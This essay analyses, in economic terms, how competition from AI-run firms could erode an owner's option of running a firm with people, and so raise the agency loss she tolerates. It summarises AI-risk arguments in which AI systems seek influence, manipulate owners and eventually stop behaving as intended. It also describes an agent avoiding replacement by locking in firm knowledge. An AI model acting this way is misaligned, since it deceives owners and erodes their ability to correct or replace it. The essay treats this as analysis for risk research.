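# How competition from AI-run firms could erode the option of running a firm without AI

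## What limits the loss an owner will accept from an agent

In economics, a principal delegates work, and some of the decisions it involves, to an agent. Shareholders delegate to a chief executive, for example, and a house seller to an estate agent. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal and wants somewhat different things, so the principal gets less than a perfectly faithful agent would deliver. Most of the theory concerns human agents, but companies now build AI agents, which plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economic theory and the common law of agency to the problems these systems raise.

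An owner who delegates a firm to AI agents can, in principle, go back to running it with people. This limits how much misdirected work the owner will accept, because past some point the firm would do better without the agents. Competition from AI-run firms, where AI agents make most operating decisions, could weaken this limit, because a firm run by people may earn little or nothing against them. The owner would then have no good reason to go back, even if the agents served the owner badly.

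### The bound on tolerated loss

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divided agency costs into three parts. The first is what the principal spends on monitoring, which includes budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as watching the agent. The second is anything the agent spends on bonding, meaning guarantees that it won't harm the principal or will make good the harm if it does. The third is the residual loss, the money value of the gap that nearly always remains between what the agent decides and what would have been best for the principal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines agency loss for AI agents more narrowly, as the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does. An owner deciding whether to delegate also has to count the cost of checking, so agency loss is best taken as everything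 she loses because the agent doesn't do exactly what she wants, including that cost.

Take a firm that sells machine parts to factories. Its owner can hand it to AI agents, which would set prices, order stock and negotiate with suppliers, or she can run it with people. Let *V* be what the AI-run firm would be worth to her if there were no agency loss at all, and let *L* be the agency loss, so that what she really gets is *V* − *L*. Let *F* be the worth of her best alternative, which is to run the firm with people: her human-run fallback. Economists call what a party gets by declining a deal its outside option, and they call the requirement that a deal leave each party at least as well off as its outside option a participation constraint. Hers is

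*V* − *L* ≥ *F*, or, rearranged, *L* ≤ *V* − *F*.

The most she will tolerate losing is therefore *V* − *F*. If the AI-run firm is worth 120 before agency loss and the human-run firm is worth 100, the bound is 20. She keeps agents that cost her 15, since she still has 105, but if they cost her 25 she is left with 95 and goes back to people. If the human-run firm is instead worth nothing, the bound rises to 120, and she keeps agents that cost her 25 or even 100.

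Political scientists use much the same set-up. The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) models a legislature that can either make policy itself or hand the job to a better-informed agency, and compares the benefit of the agency's expertise with the drawbacks of delegating. In both cases, the loss that the owner or legislature will accept from an agent depends on its best alternative. If the owner could sell her warehouse for 30, or hire agents from another AI supplier, *F* could not fall below what the better option would bring. It could fall to zero only if all her alternatives were worth nothing.

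The bound is the most an owner would put up with losing, and her actual loss may be much smaller. A tenant who would pay 2,000 a month to stay in a flat may well be paying 900. Similarly, an owner with no fallback may lose only 5 if her agents are faithful and cheap to check. Her losses will approach the bound only if something drives them up, such as agents whose errors grow or an AI supplier that knows she can't leave.

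A fall in *F* does not necessarily raise the bound, *V* − *F*, because rivals that undercut the owner's human-run firm will also compete with her AI-run firm and lower *V*. If *F* falls from 100 to 0 and *V* from 120 to 40, the bound rises only from 20 to 40, though it grows from a sixth of the firm's value to all of it. If *F* instead falls to 50 and *V* to 60, the bound shrinks to 10. Someone who expects AI-run rivals to ruin human-run firms would therefore still have to show that the bound rises as a result and that actual losses rise with it.

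The inequality also assumes that the owner can see the loss and act on it. Suppose that *V* is 120 and *F* is 100, and that she believes she loses 10 by using agents when she really loses 50. She keeps them and gets 70, when she could have had 100 without them. Even an owner with accurate beliefs has to decide based on an expected loss. If she has a 90% chance of losing 10 and a 10% chance of losing 110, the expected loss is 20, exactly at the bound, but if she accepts it she may end up with 10. Replacing the agents also costs money. If she has let her staff go, and hiring and training new people would cost 30, her fallback is worth 70 and the bound is 50, even before any rival has done anything.

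So far *F* has been a given number, but the claim at issue is that it depends on other firms. *F* is what the parts firm would earn if people ran it while AI-run rivals competed with it. If those rivals sell the same parts for less than it costs the owner to have her staff handle them, *F* can fall toward zero even if her own firm hasn't changed. *F* is therefore different from the pre-AI baseline, the 100 she earned before any of her rivals had AI agents. If *F* is zero, an owner whose agents leave her with 30 is 70 worse off than she was before AI, but still 30 better off than if she dismissed them.

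### Where the question arose

The dispute behind this argument began in March 2019, when *What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), described two ways people could lose control to AI without a sudden takeover. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and the measures gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. Companies pursue profit at first by serving customers and later mostly by manipulating them. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, while advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has had an impact. (These owners can't see their agency loss.) In the second, training produces systems that seek influence for themselves, because performing well on the training objective is a good way to gain influence. Early on, these systems gain influence by being useful, for instance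 by providing services that make money for themselves and their owners. Much later, when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, they stop behaving as intended.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) read Christiano's argument as a claim about agency and thought it inconsistent with what economists know. He distinguished agency rents, the extra that agents earn because principals can't see everything they know and do, from agency failure, in which the principal gets less of what she wants whether or not the agent gains. He thought both plausibly scale with the value of the work. If so, and if agents cost the parts firm a tenth of its worth, then doubling *V* from 120 to 240 doubles the loss from 12 to 24, and the owner's share doubles too. Christiano's argument seemed to require losses that grow so much faster than value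 that people end up worse off than before, and Hanson knew of nothing in the agency literature to support this. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when actions are hidden, when outcomes are noisy, and when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, and their models typically assume perfectly rational agents already. Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing people to manage the kingdom, and he suspected that the child would be better off with more capable candidates.

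Christiano answered the example by considering the neighbouring kingdoms. The child loses when the king next door acquires much smarter advisers, because competition between the kingdoms then becomes too complex for a child to follow, and the child has to defer more and more to advisers at home. As in the argument about the fallback, the child's prospects of ruling without advisers have worsened, even if the advisers at home are as faithful as before.

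Hanson was unpersuaded, and asked for a concrete model in which two competitors both end up worse off because the agents available to them have become smarter. In a simple example, two firms that make parts each earn 100 with human staff. AI agents cut both firms' costs, the firms cut their prices until *V* is 70 for each, and each loses 10 to its agents. Both owners now have 60, and either would get nothing by going back to people alone. Of the 40 that each has lost, 30 was lost to price competition, which benefited customers, and only 10 is agency loss. So Hanson could be right that agency losses stay in proportion while Christiano is right that the fallback disappears, because the two claims concern different terms of the inequality.

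Stuart Armstrong (2019) raised a different objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, pointing out that advisers have betrayed plenty of child monarchs. Richard III, as protector, deposed the young Edward V of England, who was then probably killed. In the kingdom of Ayutthaya, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study settings in which institutions punish gross abuse, and it's an open question whether institutions could do that to powerful AI agents. The list is weak evidence about clever agents. One reader noted the selection bias and suggested comparing how often advisers depose children with how often they depose adult rulers. But the examples do show that the participation constraint assumes the owner can decline the arrangement, which Edward V had no way to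 do once he could see how it was harming him.

It is a little unclear how much Hanson and Christiano actually disagreed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson recalled being "baffled" when Christiano said he had not meant an agency problem, since Hanson had taken that to be the whole point of the post. When Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano directly for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), he told them that he didn't expect unusually high agency rents. He worried that ordinary rents would enrich AI systems as a group and so reduce humans' share of influence over the future. On his view, humans would still grow richer in absolute terms unless conflict with the AI systems left them poorer. He compared this to the rise of China, which he thought makes Americans better off in absolute terms as long as no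 conflict follows.

Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature is compatible with Christiano's story but can't settle it, because it covers how much agents extract and not what they do with it afterwards. They also doubted that it could settle how much AI agents would extract. More complex and opaque tasks raise these rents, and competition between easily copied agents lowers them. Results depend heavily on the details of each model, and despite a long search they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. That last gap weakens Hanson's case more than the others do, since people are worried about AI agents that outthink their owners. The gap shows that economists had hardly studied this situation, not that losses would be large.

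### Whether people would stop using AIs they cannot hold to a contract

Carlier and Davidson, in their reply to Armstrong, granted that most agency models assume enforceable contracts, and that this assumption fails if AI systems become too powerful for human institutions to punish. But if contracts with AIs could not be enforced, they wrote, "people will promptly realise and stop using AIs". So where people use AIs, we should expect the contracts to be enforceable.

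The inference works only if the owner has a fallback worth returning to. Suppose that without enforcement the agents cost the parts firm 60 of its 120, leaving 60. An owner whose human-run firm is worth 100 will stop using the agents, but one whose human-run firm is worth nothing will continue. An outsider can infer from an owner's continued use of the agents only that she believes the loss is no more than *V* − *F*. Her continued use therefore suggests that something is keeping the agents in line when the fallback is good, but it is almost no evidence about whether her contracts hold when the fallback is gone.

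In a comment on Carlier and Davidson's review, one reader called the remark plausible but debatable. The reader argued that people need some room for trial and error to realise promptly that contracts aren't holding, and that they wouldn't have it if AI capabilities jumped suddenly or if the systems behaved well until it was too late. In Christiano's first scenario, most people might be content and growing richer, with no wish to stop, or they might notice the losses but judge the benefits larger. The reader added that competition could still turn such a situation into a catastrophe, but accepted that people's ability to notice and react is some reason to expect enforceable contracts where AIs are in use. That seems fair as long as people can still go back to running firms without AI.

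In a footnote to their review, Carlier and Davidson considered a principal who knows that an agent might do something catastrophic but delegates anyway, under competitive pressure or in wartime. They suspected that economic models would confirm that principals take such risks when competition is fierce enough, because they expect to benefit even though the expected effect on humanity is harmful. They left the case to public economics, which studies the harms people's choices impose on others. That is a reasonable division of labour, but the case fits poorly with the remark in their main text, because such a principal has noticed the danger and has not stopped.

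"People" is also ambiguous between one owner and all of them. In the earlier example, each owner loses 60 out of 120 to agents they can't control. An owner who went back to human staff alone would earn nothing, because AI-run rivals would undercut them, but if all the owners went back together, each would earn 100 again. They might also have to police their agreement, because a single firm that kept its agents could be worth far more than 120 against human-run rivals. If it were worth 200, it would keep 140 even after losing 60. An agreement among the firms of one country would also leave out their foreign competitors. In Christiano's post, some states try to slow down, and they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

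## How rivals and bankruptcy set the value of running a firm without AI

An owner who dismisses her AI agents while her rivals keep theirs has to sell at whatever price the rivals' costs allow. Economists modeled this situation long before AI agents existed, because it arises whenever a firm's competitors get better at their work. Their models show when *F*, the value of her human-run fallback, should fall and what would bring it to zero.

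### Why firms close without changing anything

Hopenhayn (1992), in *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium*, modelled an industry of many small firms that sell the same product and cannot influence its price. Each firm's productivity rises and falls by chance, and each pays a fixed cost for every year it stays open. Every year the owner compares what she expects to earn by staying with what she would get by leaving, which Hopenhayn sets at zero. The firm closes if its productivity falls below the exit threshold, the level at which the two are equal. Because the owner counts future earnings, she may keep the firm open through a bad year or two if productivity is likely to recover. Such turnover is common, and Hopenhayn reports that over a five-year period more than 40% of manufacturing firms disappear and new ones take their place.

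The threshold moves when other firms change. New firms keep entering the industry until an entrant can expect only enough profit to cover the cost of setting up. If entrants bring better methods, they reach that point at a lower price, which cuts the profit of every existing firm. Some firms that were above the threshold are now below it, though they work as they did before. (Hopenhayn derives the reverse case, in which worse entrants lower the threshold, but he needs a technical condition, such as an industry too small to move wages.) *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994) fits a related model to American tyre makers, many of which closed in the 1920s. The data suggest that firms closed because they failed to adopt technology such as the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine that dates from 1916. The number of cars sold doesn't appear to explain the closures.

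Rivals can also drive a firm out by raising the price of its inputs. *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity* (Melitz, 2003) models what happens when a country opens to trade. Selling abroad carries a fixed cost that only the more productive firms can afford. Those firms expand, and new ones enter in the hope of joining them, which increases demand for workers and bids up the real wage. The least productive firms can't pay it and close. Foreign goods don't undercut any firm in this model, because Melitz uses a form of demand in which firms' mark-ups never change. He warns that this leaves out a channel that may matter. Firms of middling productivity stay open with lower profits, though some of them sell more than before.

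AI-run rivals would put pressure on a human-run parts firm mostly through price. They might bid up warehouse rents, but they employ few people, and if many firms did the same, wages could well fall, which would help an owner who still employs people. A price cut of 0.20 on each part does her no harm if the labour in each part also becomes 0.20 cheaper. Melitz's mechanism could therefore run in reverse here, and someone who expects *F* to collapse has to believe that AI-run firms' costs will fall faster than wages. Both models also compare settled industries before and after a change, so they don't describe the years in between, when an owner would be deciding whether to go back.

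### How 100 becomes 24

Suppose the parts firm, with human staff, sells 10,000 parts a year at 10 each. Each part costs 8 to buy and handle, and fixed costs such as rent are 10,000 a year. The firm therefore earns 10,000 a year, or 10 if we count in thousands. At a discount rate of 10%, 110 next year is worth 100 today, and a profit of 10 a year for ever is worth 100.

If AI-run rivals push the price down by 0.20 every year and the human-run firm's costs stay the same, its profit falls by 2 a year. It earns 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, then closes because it would earn nothing in the sixth year and lose money in the seventh. The table shows what the human-run firm's remaining years of operation are worth at the start of each year, and the bound on tolerated loss if *V*, the value of the AI-run firm before agency loss, stays at 120.

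| Year | Price of a part | Profit that year | Fallback *F* | Bound *V* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10 | 24 | 96 |
| 2 | 9.80 | 8 | 17 | 103 |
| 3 | 9.60 | 6 | 10 | 110 |
| 4 | 9.40 | 4 | 5 | 115 |
| 5 | 9.20 | 2 | 2 | 118 |
| 6 | 9.00 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Most of the damage comes at the start. In the first year the firm still earns 10, but it is already worth 24 instead of 100 because its expected future earnings have fallen. The bound has risen from 20 to 96. An owner who judged her fallback by last year's accounts would value it at about four times its true worth, and might dismiss her agents when she would do better to keep them.

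The result depends heavily on how long rivals keep improving. If they improved only once, so that the firm earned 10 this year and 8 in every later year, it would be worth 82 and the bound would be 38. If its profit fell by 1 a year instead of 2, it would last ten years and be worth 39. A single advance by rivals, unless it is very large, leaves the owner with a decent fallback, whereas continuing progress pushes *F* toward zero. Holding *V* at 120 also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because cheaper parts would reduce the AI-run firm's earnings too.

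### Why the fallback stops at zero

The right to close is very valuable to this owner. If she had to keep trading forever while profit fell by 2 a year, to 0, −2, −4 and so on, the human-run firm would be worth −100 today. Hopenhayn's and Melitz's models both allow owners to close. In Melitz's model, a firm's value is the larger of zero and the sum of its expected future profits.

Closing does not cancel debts, however, and here the owner also needs limited liability, the rule that the owners of a company can lose only what they have put into it. If the parts firm closes owing its bank 30 and has 10 left, the bank loses 20 and she loses nothing further. Without the rule she would owe the other 20 herself, and her fallback could be negative. (A bank that sees this coming may ask for a personal guarantee, which puts the debt back on her.)

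Since *F* can't be negative, the bound *V* − *F* can't exceed *V*. An owner whose AI-run firm is worth 120 before agency loss will never knowingly accept an expected loss of more than 120, however bad her alternatives are. But limited liability also protects her when the AI-run firm fails. If its agents do 500 of damage to customers and suppliers, she loses her 120 and other people bear the rest. *L* includes only the owner's losses, so the bound doesn't limit the harm to others.

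### Cash, bad luck and the chance of ruin

The firm in the table closes on schedule. Real firms also fail because of a run of bad luck, sometimes while they are still profitable on average. Let *x* be the cash a firm starts with, let *m* be its average profit per year after whatever the owner takes out, and let *s*² be the variance of that profit, a measure of how widely it swings. The firm fails if its cash ever runs out. If the swings follow a normal distribution and are independent of one another, the probability that it eventually fails is

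exp(−2*mx*/*s*²) if *m* is positive, and 1 otherwise.

Dutta and Radner's *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999) gives the result as a probability of survival. Insurers use the same formula to assess whether claims will exhaust their capital, and Maher's *A Note on the Ruin Problem with Risky Investments* calls it a well-known "back of the envelope" calculation.

To lose all of its 10 in cash, a firm must first lose 5 and then lose another 5. Once it has lost the first 5, losing the second is just as likely as losing the first was, so the chance of losing 10 is the chance of losing 5, squared. Each extra unit of cash therefore multiplies the chance of ruin by the same factor, which means the chance has the form exp(−*kx*) for some *k*. We can find *k* because the chance of ruin today must equal its average value a moment from now, after cash has gone up or down.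 If the swings in cash are normally distributed, this holds only if −*km* + *k*²*s*²/2 = 0, which gives *k* = 2*m*/*s*².

A firm with 10 in cash and a profit variance of 20 has a 14% chance of eventually failing if its average profit is 2, and a 37% chance if the average is 1. Larger reserves can partly make up for low profits. With 20 in cash, the firm that averages 1 also has a 14% chance of failing, but a firm that averages 0.1 would need 200 in cash to be that safe. A firm that averages 0 is certain to fail eventually, however much cash it holds.

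*m* is the firm's average yearly profit after the owner's withdrawals. If the firm makes 2 a year on average and she withdraws half of it to live on, *m* is 1. If she withdraws all of it, *m* is 0 and the firm will eventually go bankrupt.

How much cash an owner has when she goes back to human staff also depends on what her agents did before she dismissed them. If they have lost half of her 10, she restarts the human-run firm with 5, and at an average profit of 2 its chance of failing is 37% instead of 14%. To keep the option of going back, an owner should therefore act well before her losses reach the bound, or keep some cash where the agents can't touch it.

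Competition mainly affects *m*. Farm economists have called this process a treadmill since the 1950s, and Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation* describes the steps. The first farmers to adopt a cheaper technique still sell at the old price and make a windfall. As others follow, output rises and the price falls. Farmers who haven't adopted the technique earn less for the same work, and the last of them drop out. Those who have adopted it don't keep the gain for long, because thousands of farmers sell the same crop and none controls its price.

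In Red Queen competition, a firm must keep improving just to hold its place. The name comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she has to run to stay where she is. To keep earning 10 while the price falls by 0.20 a year, the human-run parts firm would have to cut the cost of each part from 8 to 7 within five years. If it managed half of that, its profit would still fall by 1 a year. The ruin formula makes such a firm look safer than it is because it holds *m* constant. The 14% chance of ruin applies only to a firm whose average profit stays at 2, and a firm that slides steadily from 2 to zero is certain to fail.

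But a firm that is certain to fail can still be worth something. Dutta and Radner's main result is that an owner who maximises the expected value of what she takes out of a firm is sure to see it fail eventually. She can't enjoy cash that stays in the firm, so she pays out everything above a certain level, and sooner or later a run of losses uses up what she left in. Owners who take out less can give their firms some chance of lasting for ever, but they are worse off on average. The firm in the table was also certain to close, yet it was worth 24. To work out *F*, we need to know both whether the firm will fail and how much the owner collects before it does.

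### What could hold the fallback up

So far we have assumed that the owner's only asset is a way of working and that customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Few owners are in exactly that position.

Many firms have assets they can sell when they close. Dutta and Radner let the owner of a firm in distress choose between raising new money and scrapping the firm for the value of its assets. Suppose the parts firm owns its warehouse and could sell it for 30 on closing. The owner should now run the firm for four years and then sell, because in the fifth year she would earn only 2 from the business, while 30 in the bank at 10% would earn her 3. Her fallback is worth 43 instead of 24, and the bound is 77 instead of 96. The resale value protects the owner but doesn't help her staff, because the human-run firm closes a year earlier than it would have without the warehouse.

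This protection is also uncertain. Surviving rivals often want what the others leave behind, and on the farm treadmill they take over the resources of those who drop out. An AI-run parts firm would want a warehouse near a motorway but would have less use for an office with forty desks. If many human-run firms closed at once, even good warehouses might sell cheaply.

Land and licences can be worth more as rivals improve, because nobody can easily make more of them. In Hopenhayn's model, a higher cost of entry protects the firms already in the industry and lowers the exit threshold. A cap on the number of licences would do something similar for human-run firms if it kept AI-run ones out. But if an AI-run firm can buy a licence, the owner of a human-run firm may do best to sell hers. A licence worth 60 to an AI-run firm gives her a fallback of at least 60 without giving her a reason to employ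 anyone. A licence protects the human-run firm itself only if it requires human work, for example by obliging a qualified person to make each decision.

Some customers may pay extra to deal with people. How many would do so is an empirical question, but the extra could be large because fewer customers would have to cover the firm's fixed costs. Suppose a fifth of the parts firm's customers stay loyal and buy 2,000 parts a year. Fixed costs of 10,000 then add 5 to the 8 it costs to supply each part, so the firm needs a price of 13, while rivals' prices are heading below 9. If it could move to smaller premises and cut its fixed costs to 2,000, it would need only 9. A loyal minority can therefore keep a human-run firm in business, though probably a much smaller one, and the owner's fallback is the value of that smaller firm.

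A human-run firm is better protected from AI-run rivals when its product is a poor substitute for theirs. In Melitz's model, the ratio of two firms' revenues is the ratio of their productivities raised to the power σ − 1, where σ measures how readily customers switch to a product that becomes relatively cheaper. If an AI-run rival is twice as productive as the human-run firm, the human-run firm earns half the rival's revenue when σ is 2, a sixteenth when σ is 5, and about a five-hundredth when σ is 10. Standard machine parts probably belong near the top of that range, and a well-liked restaurant near the bottom. Revenue never reaches zero in this formula, but firms also have a fixed cost, and a firm closes once its revenue falls below σ times that cost, because it is then losing money.

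"Toward zero" is thus a fair description of where the fallback's value is heading for an owner who sells standard goods, rents everything she uses and faces rivals that keep improving. The fallback may lose little value for an owner with land in a good place or a product that nobody can copy. The argument is also stronger as a claim about human-run firms than about their owners, since several of the owners' protections work by giving them a better use for their property than employing people.

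### Leaving AI alone and leaving it together

If every other parts firm went back to people along with her, the owner's fallback would be worth about 100 again. In the first year of the table, she will accept losing up to 96 out of 120 if she has to go back alone, but only up to 20 if all the owners could go back together. Each owner will therefore accept a loss between 20 and 96 on her own, although they would all do better to refuse it together.

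Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyse a similar trap with a different cause. In their model, firms replace workers with AI, and the workers, who are also customers, then spend less. Each firm keeps all its wage savings but bears only its share of the lost spending, while its rivals bear the rest. All firms produce the same amount and sell at the same price, so none of them undercuts another.

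Suppose ten firms have 100 tasks each, and each firm earns 100 while people do all the work. Automating a task saves a firm 0.3 but reduces customers' spending by 0.5. The ten firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automates bears only 0.05 of it. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the cost of fitting AI into the firm, which the full model includes. If all ten firms automate everything, each earns 80. A firm that then goes back to using only people earns 55, because it still loses sales from its rivals' layoffs and gives up its own savings. A firm that automated while the other nine did not would earn 125. Automating earns a firm 25 more whatever the others do, so all ten automate, and each earns 20 less than if none had.

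For the same reason, promises don't help. Each firm gains by breaking its word even if it is sure that the others will keep theirs. Talking could settle the matter if each firm just wanted to do the same as the others. A tax on profits doesn't help either, because it takes the same share of what a firm earns with AI and without it, and so doesn't change which choice earns more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task works if it equals the damage that automating the task does to other firms, which is 0.45 here. Automating would then cost a firm 20 instead of earning it 25.

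Their model has no agency loss. If we add a loss of 20 for each of the ten firms, each is left with 60, which is more than the 55 it would get by giving up AI alone but far less than the 100 it would get if all ten gave it up together. Rivals' automation takes 45 from a firm whether or not it uses AI itself. The fallback *F* therefore falls from 100 to 55, but this doesn't raise the bound, because *V* also falls, from 125 to 80, and the difference between them stays at 25.

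Giving up AI together makes these owners richer only because each automated task reduces spending by more than it cuts costs. If automating a task saved 0.6, all ten firms would earn 110 with AI and 100 without it, so the owners would gain from giving it up only if agency loss cost each of them more than 10.

Who pays for a joint retreat also depends on the cause of the trap. When the problem is lost spending, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that restraint makes both workers and owners better off. When the problem is undercutting, as in the parts industry, owners recover their profit from customers, who again pay 10 for something they could have bought for 9. A competition authority might well treat such an agreement as a cartel. Similarly, trade in Melitz's model always raises welfare even though it closes firms. Protecting the human-run fallback may still be worth the higher prices that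 customers pay.

Unlike a private agreement, a rule that bound every rival would remove the advantage of being the one firm that cheats. It could tax AI agents or ban them from certain decisions, and it could apply only some of the time. Suppose a regulator could order every parts firm to stop using a faulty AI system on the same day. An owner who discovered that her agents were robbing her would then not have to choose between keeping them and a fallback worth 24, because her rivals would be going back to people too. Like a private agreement, though, the rule would fail if imported parts escaped it.

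### When staff lose the skill to take over

The fallback can also lose value if staff lose their skills, even when rivals change nothing. The table kept the human-run firm's costs at 8 a part throughout, which assumes its staff can still do the work. People who have spent five years approving what agents propose may be slower at negotiating with suppliers and may have forgotten which ones deliver late. If their mistakes raise the cost of a part from 8 to 9, the human-run firm earns nothing even at the old price of 10, and *F* falls from 100 to zero.

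*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models this kind of decay. Each person has a stock of unaided ability that shrinks by a fixed fraction every period, and only deliberate practice and work done without AI rebuild it. If the stock starts at 100 and loses 10% a year, someone who hands everything to AI and never practises is down to 59 after five years and 35 after ten. If she did half the work herself and this rebuilt 5 points a year, her ability would settle at 50. Meng counts only AI use that replaces a person's reasoning, so someone who uses AI as a tutor, or to check her own work, does not lose ability in this way.

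Competition makes the decay worse in Meng's model, because people are penalized for producing less than average, and the average rises as others hand more of their work to AI. Practice takes effort now and only later brings higher output and smaller losses when the AI fails. After a failure, someone under enough pressure to produce will use more AI to fix the problem instead of relearning the work. Meng also finds that the most able people can end up with less unaided ability than people who started out less able, because they gain the most from AI and so rely on it most. If that is right, a firm with excellent staff could lose its ability to run without AI sooner than a firm with mediocre staff.

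All of this is theory, with little evidence behind it. Meng points to a field experiment in which consultants who relied heavily on AI did worse than a control group on problems beyond the AI's reach. That shows people trusting AI when they shouldn't, which is different from losing an ability they once had. The model also fits people who use AI tools better than it fits an AI-run firm. In the model, a person's output is her ability multiplied by what AI adds, so someone with no ability produces nothing, however good the AI is. In an AI-run firm, the agents might still perform quite well after the staff had forgotten everything, in which case *F* would fall and *V* would not.

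Decay is also hard to see. While the agents work, nobody finds out whether the staff could replace them, so an owner may still believe she has a fallback after it is gone. She could test it by having people run one product line or one week in ten without AI, which would also slow the decay. That costs money that her rivals may not be spending, so a rule might be needed here too, perhaps one requiring every firm to have people do some of its work. If a rule only made all the firms stop using AI at the same time, after their staff had gone years without doing the work, the price of a part would return to 10 but supplying it would still cost 9. The human-run firm would earn nothing until its staff had relearned the work.

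## Whether competition among AI-run firms keeps agency loss small

An owner whose AI agents serve her badly can hire agents from another supplier instead of going back to people. If she doesn't, rivals with better agents may undercut her until she closes. Both possibilities could keep agency loss small even when the option of running the firm with people is worth nothing. Together they are the strongest objection to the idea that losses will grow as that option disappears.

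### Changing AI supplier

Suppose the parts firm is worth 120 before agency loss and 24 with human staff. An owner who can choose only between her present agents and people will tolerate a loss of up to 96. Now suppose that a second supplier offers equally capable agents that would cost her 5, and that moving to them would cost 3. Her best alternative is then worth 112, and she will tolerate losing only 8 to her present agents. In general, if the other supplier's agents would cost her *L*′ and the move would cost *c*, the bound is

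*L*′ + *c* or *V* − *F*, whichever is smaller.

The bound, *L*′ + *c*, doesn't depend on *F*, so it stays at 8 even if the human-run firm becomes worthless. It rises if the other supplier's agents are also bad. If she would lose 60 by using them, for example, she will tolerate losing 63 with her current supplier. The bound also rises if the other supplier's agents are less capable, reaching 28 if using them would lower *V* by 20.

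Jensen and Meckling argued that agency costs increase with the cost of replacing a manager. They expected these costs to be fairly small when the job requires little firm-specific knowledge, when owners can easily judge performance, and when finding a replacement is cheap. AI agents probably meet the last condition, since an AI supplier can start new copies whenever a customer wants them. Firm-specific knowledge could be more of a problem. After five years, the parts firm's agents hold the history of every negotiation with its suppliers. If they keep it in a form that no other system can use, *c* might be 40 instead of 3. An agent trying to avoid replacement could raise *c* this way without doing anything that looked like misconduct.

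Judging performance may be harder still. An owner who can't tell which supplier's agents are better has no reason to pay even 3 to switch. She could instead sell the firm to someone better at supervising agents, an option Jensen and Meckling discuss. If she loses 40 to her agents and a buyer would lose 10, the firm is worth 80 to her and 110 to the buyer. But selling helps only with losses that a buyer knows how to reduce.

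### A smaller firm has less to lose

The bound of 96 holds only if *V* stays at 120, but the owner's AI-run firm also has to match its rivals' lower prices. If competition cuts *V* from 120 to 30 and *F* from 100 to 24, the bound falls from 20 to 6. It rises as a share of *V*, from a sixth to a fifth, so the owner will let her agents take a slightly larger share of a much less valuable firm.

If *F* then falls to zero while *V* stays at 30, she will tolerate losing all 30, which is 1.5 times the 20 she would have tolerated before her rivals had AI. With *V* at 120, the same fall in *F* would have multiplied the bound by six, to 120.

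Competition fierce enough to ruin human-run firms will usually leave AI-run firms with only modest profits. If AI-run parts firms are cheap to set up, new ones should keep entering, as in Hopenhayn's model, until *V* is low. The bound can be large in money terms only if something protects the owner's AI-run firm from other AI-run firms without also protecting a human-run version of it. Exclusive access to an unusually good AI model would do this. An owner with that protection could lose a great deal before closing the firm, but she wouldn't be in the crowded market that the argument usually describes.

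### How rivals close a badly served firm

Suppose an AI-run firm sells 10,000 parts a year and, with perfectly faithful agents, could supply each one for $7, including rent and a normal return on the owner's money. An agency loss of $5,000 a year adds $0.50 to the cost of each part, and a loss of $20,000 adds $2. If plenty of firms lose only $5,000, the price will settle at about $7.50. A firm with an agency loss of $20,000 then spends $9 on each part it sells for $7.50, so it falls $15,000 a year short of covering its costs and closes when its cash runs out.

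This pressure is market discipline, and it doesn't depend on the owner noticing anything. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that firms survive by making profits, whatever the people in them intended or understood. In its example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still travelling are on that road, though none of them had a good reason for choosing it. Market discipline can therefore limit agency loss where the participation constraint doesn't. An owner who believes she loses 10 when she really loses 50 will keep her agents, but her firm may close anyway.

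Luck can delay this for a long time. In an example Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has prospered for years with AI agents may likewise have been lucky in its customers. Alchian also thought that greater uncertainty makes profits more likely to go to the lucky and the bold rather than the careful.

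### Whether the threat makes agents behave better

Competition lowers average agency loss by closing the worst-run firms. It is less clear whether competition also makes an agent work better inside a given firm, and economists' models of human managers disagree on this.

Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, considered an industry in which costs fall for all firms together. Suppose that new software lowers every parts maker's costs by 1 per part. If only one firm had this saving, its manager could waste all of it and still report the usual profit. But profit-seeking rivals have the saving too, so they expand. If their expansion lowers the price by 0.80, the manager has only 0.20 per part left to waste. In Hart's model, competition therefore reduces average managerial slack.

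The result depends on what managers want. Hart's managers need a minimum income and don't care about earning more, so a lower price forces them to work harder. Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, changed the assumption about what managers want and found that competition could make the problem worse. He concluded that economists did not yet understand exactly how competition affects incentives. This makes the theory hard to apply to AI agents, since we know even less about what they want.

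*Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* (Schmidt, 1997) adds the threat of closure. More competition makes the firm more likely to close, so a manager who would suffer from closure works harder. But competition also lowers profits, which can make the owner less willing to pay for high effort. In one of Schmidt's examples, effort may rise as the first competitors enter a monopolist's market, but it eventually falls as more enter.

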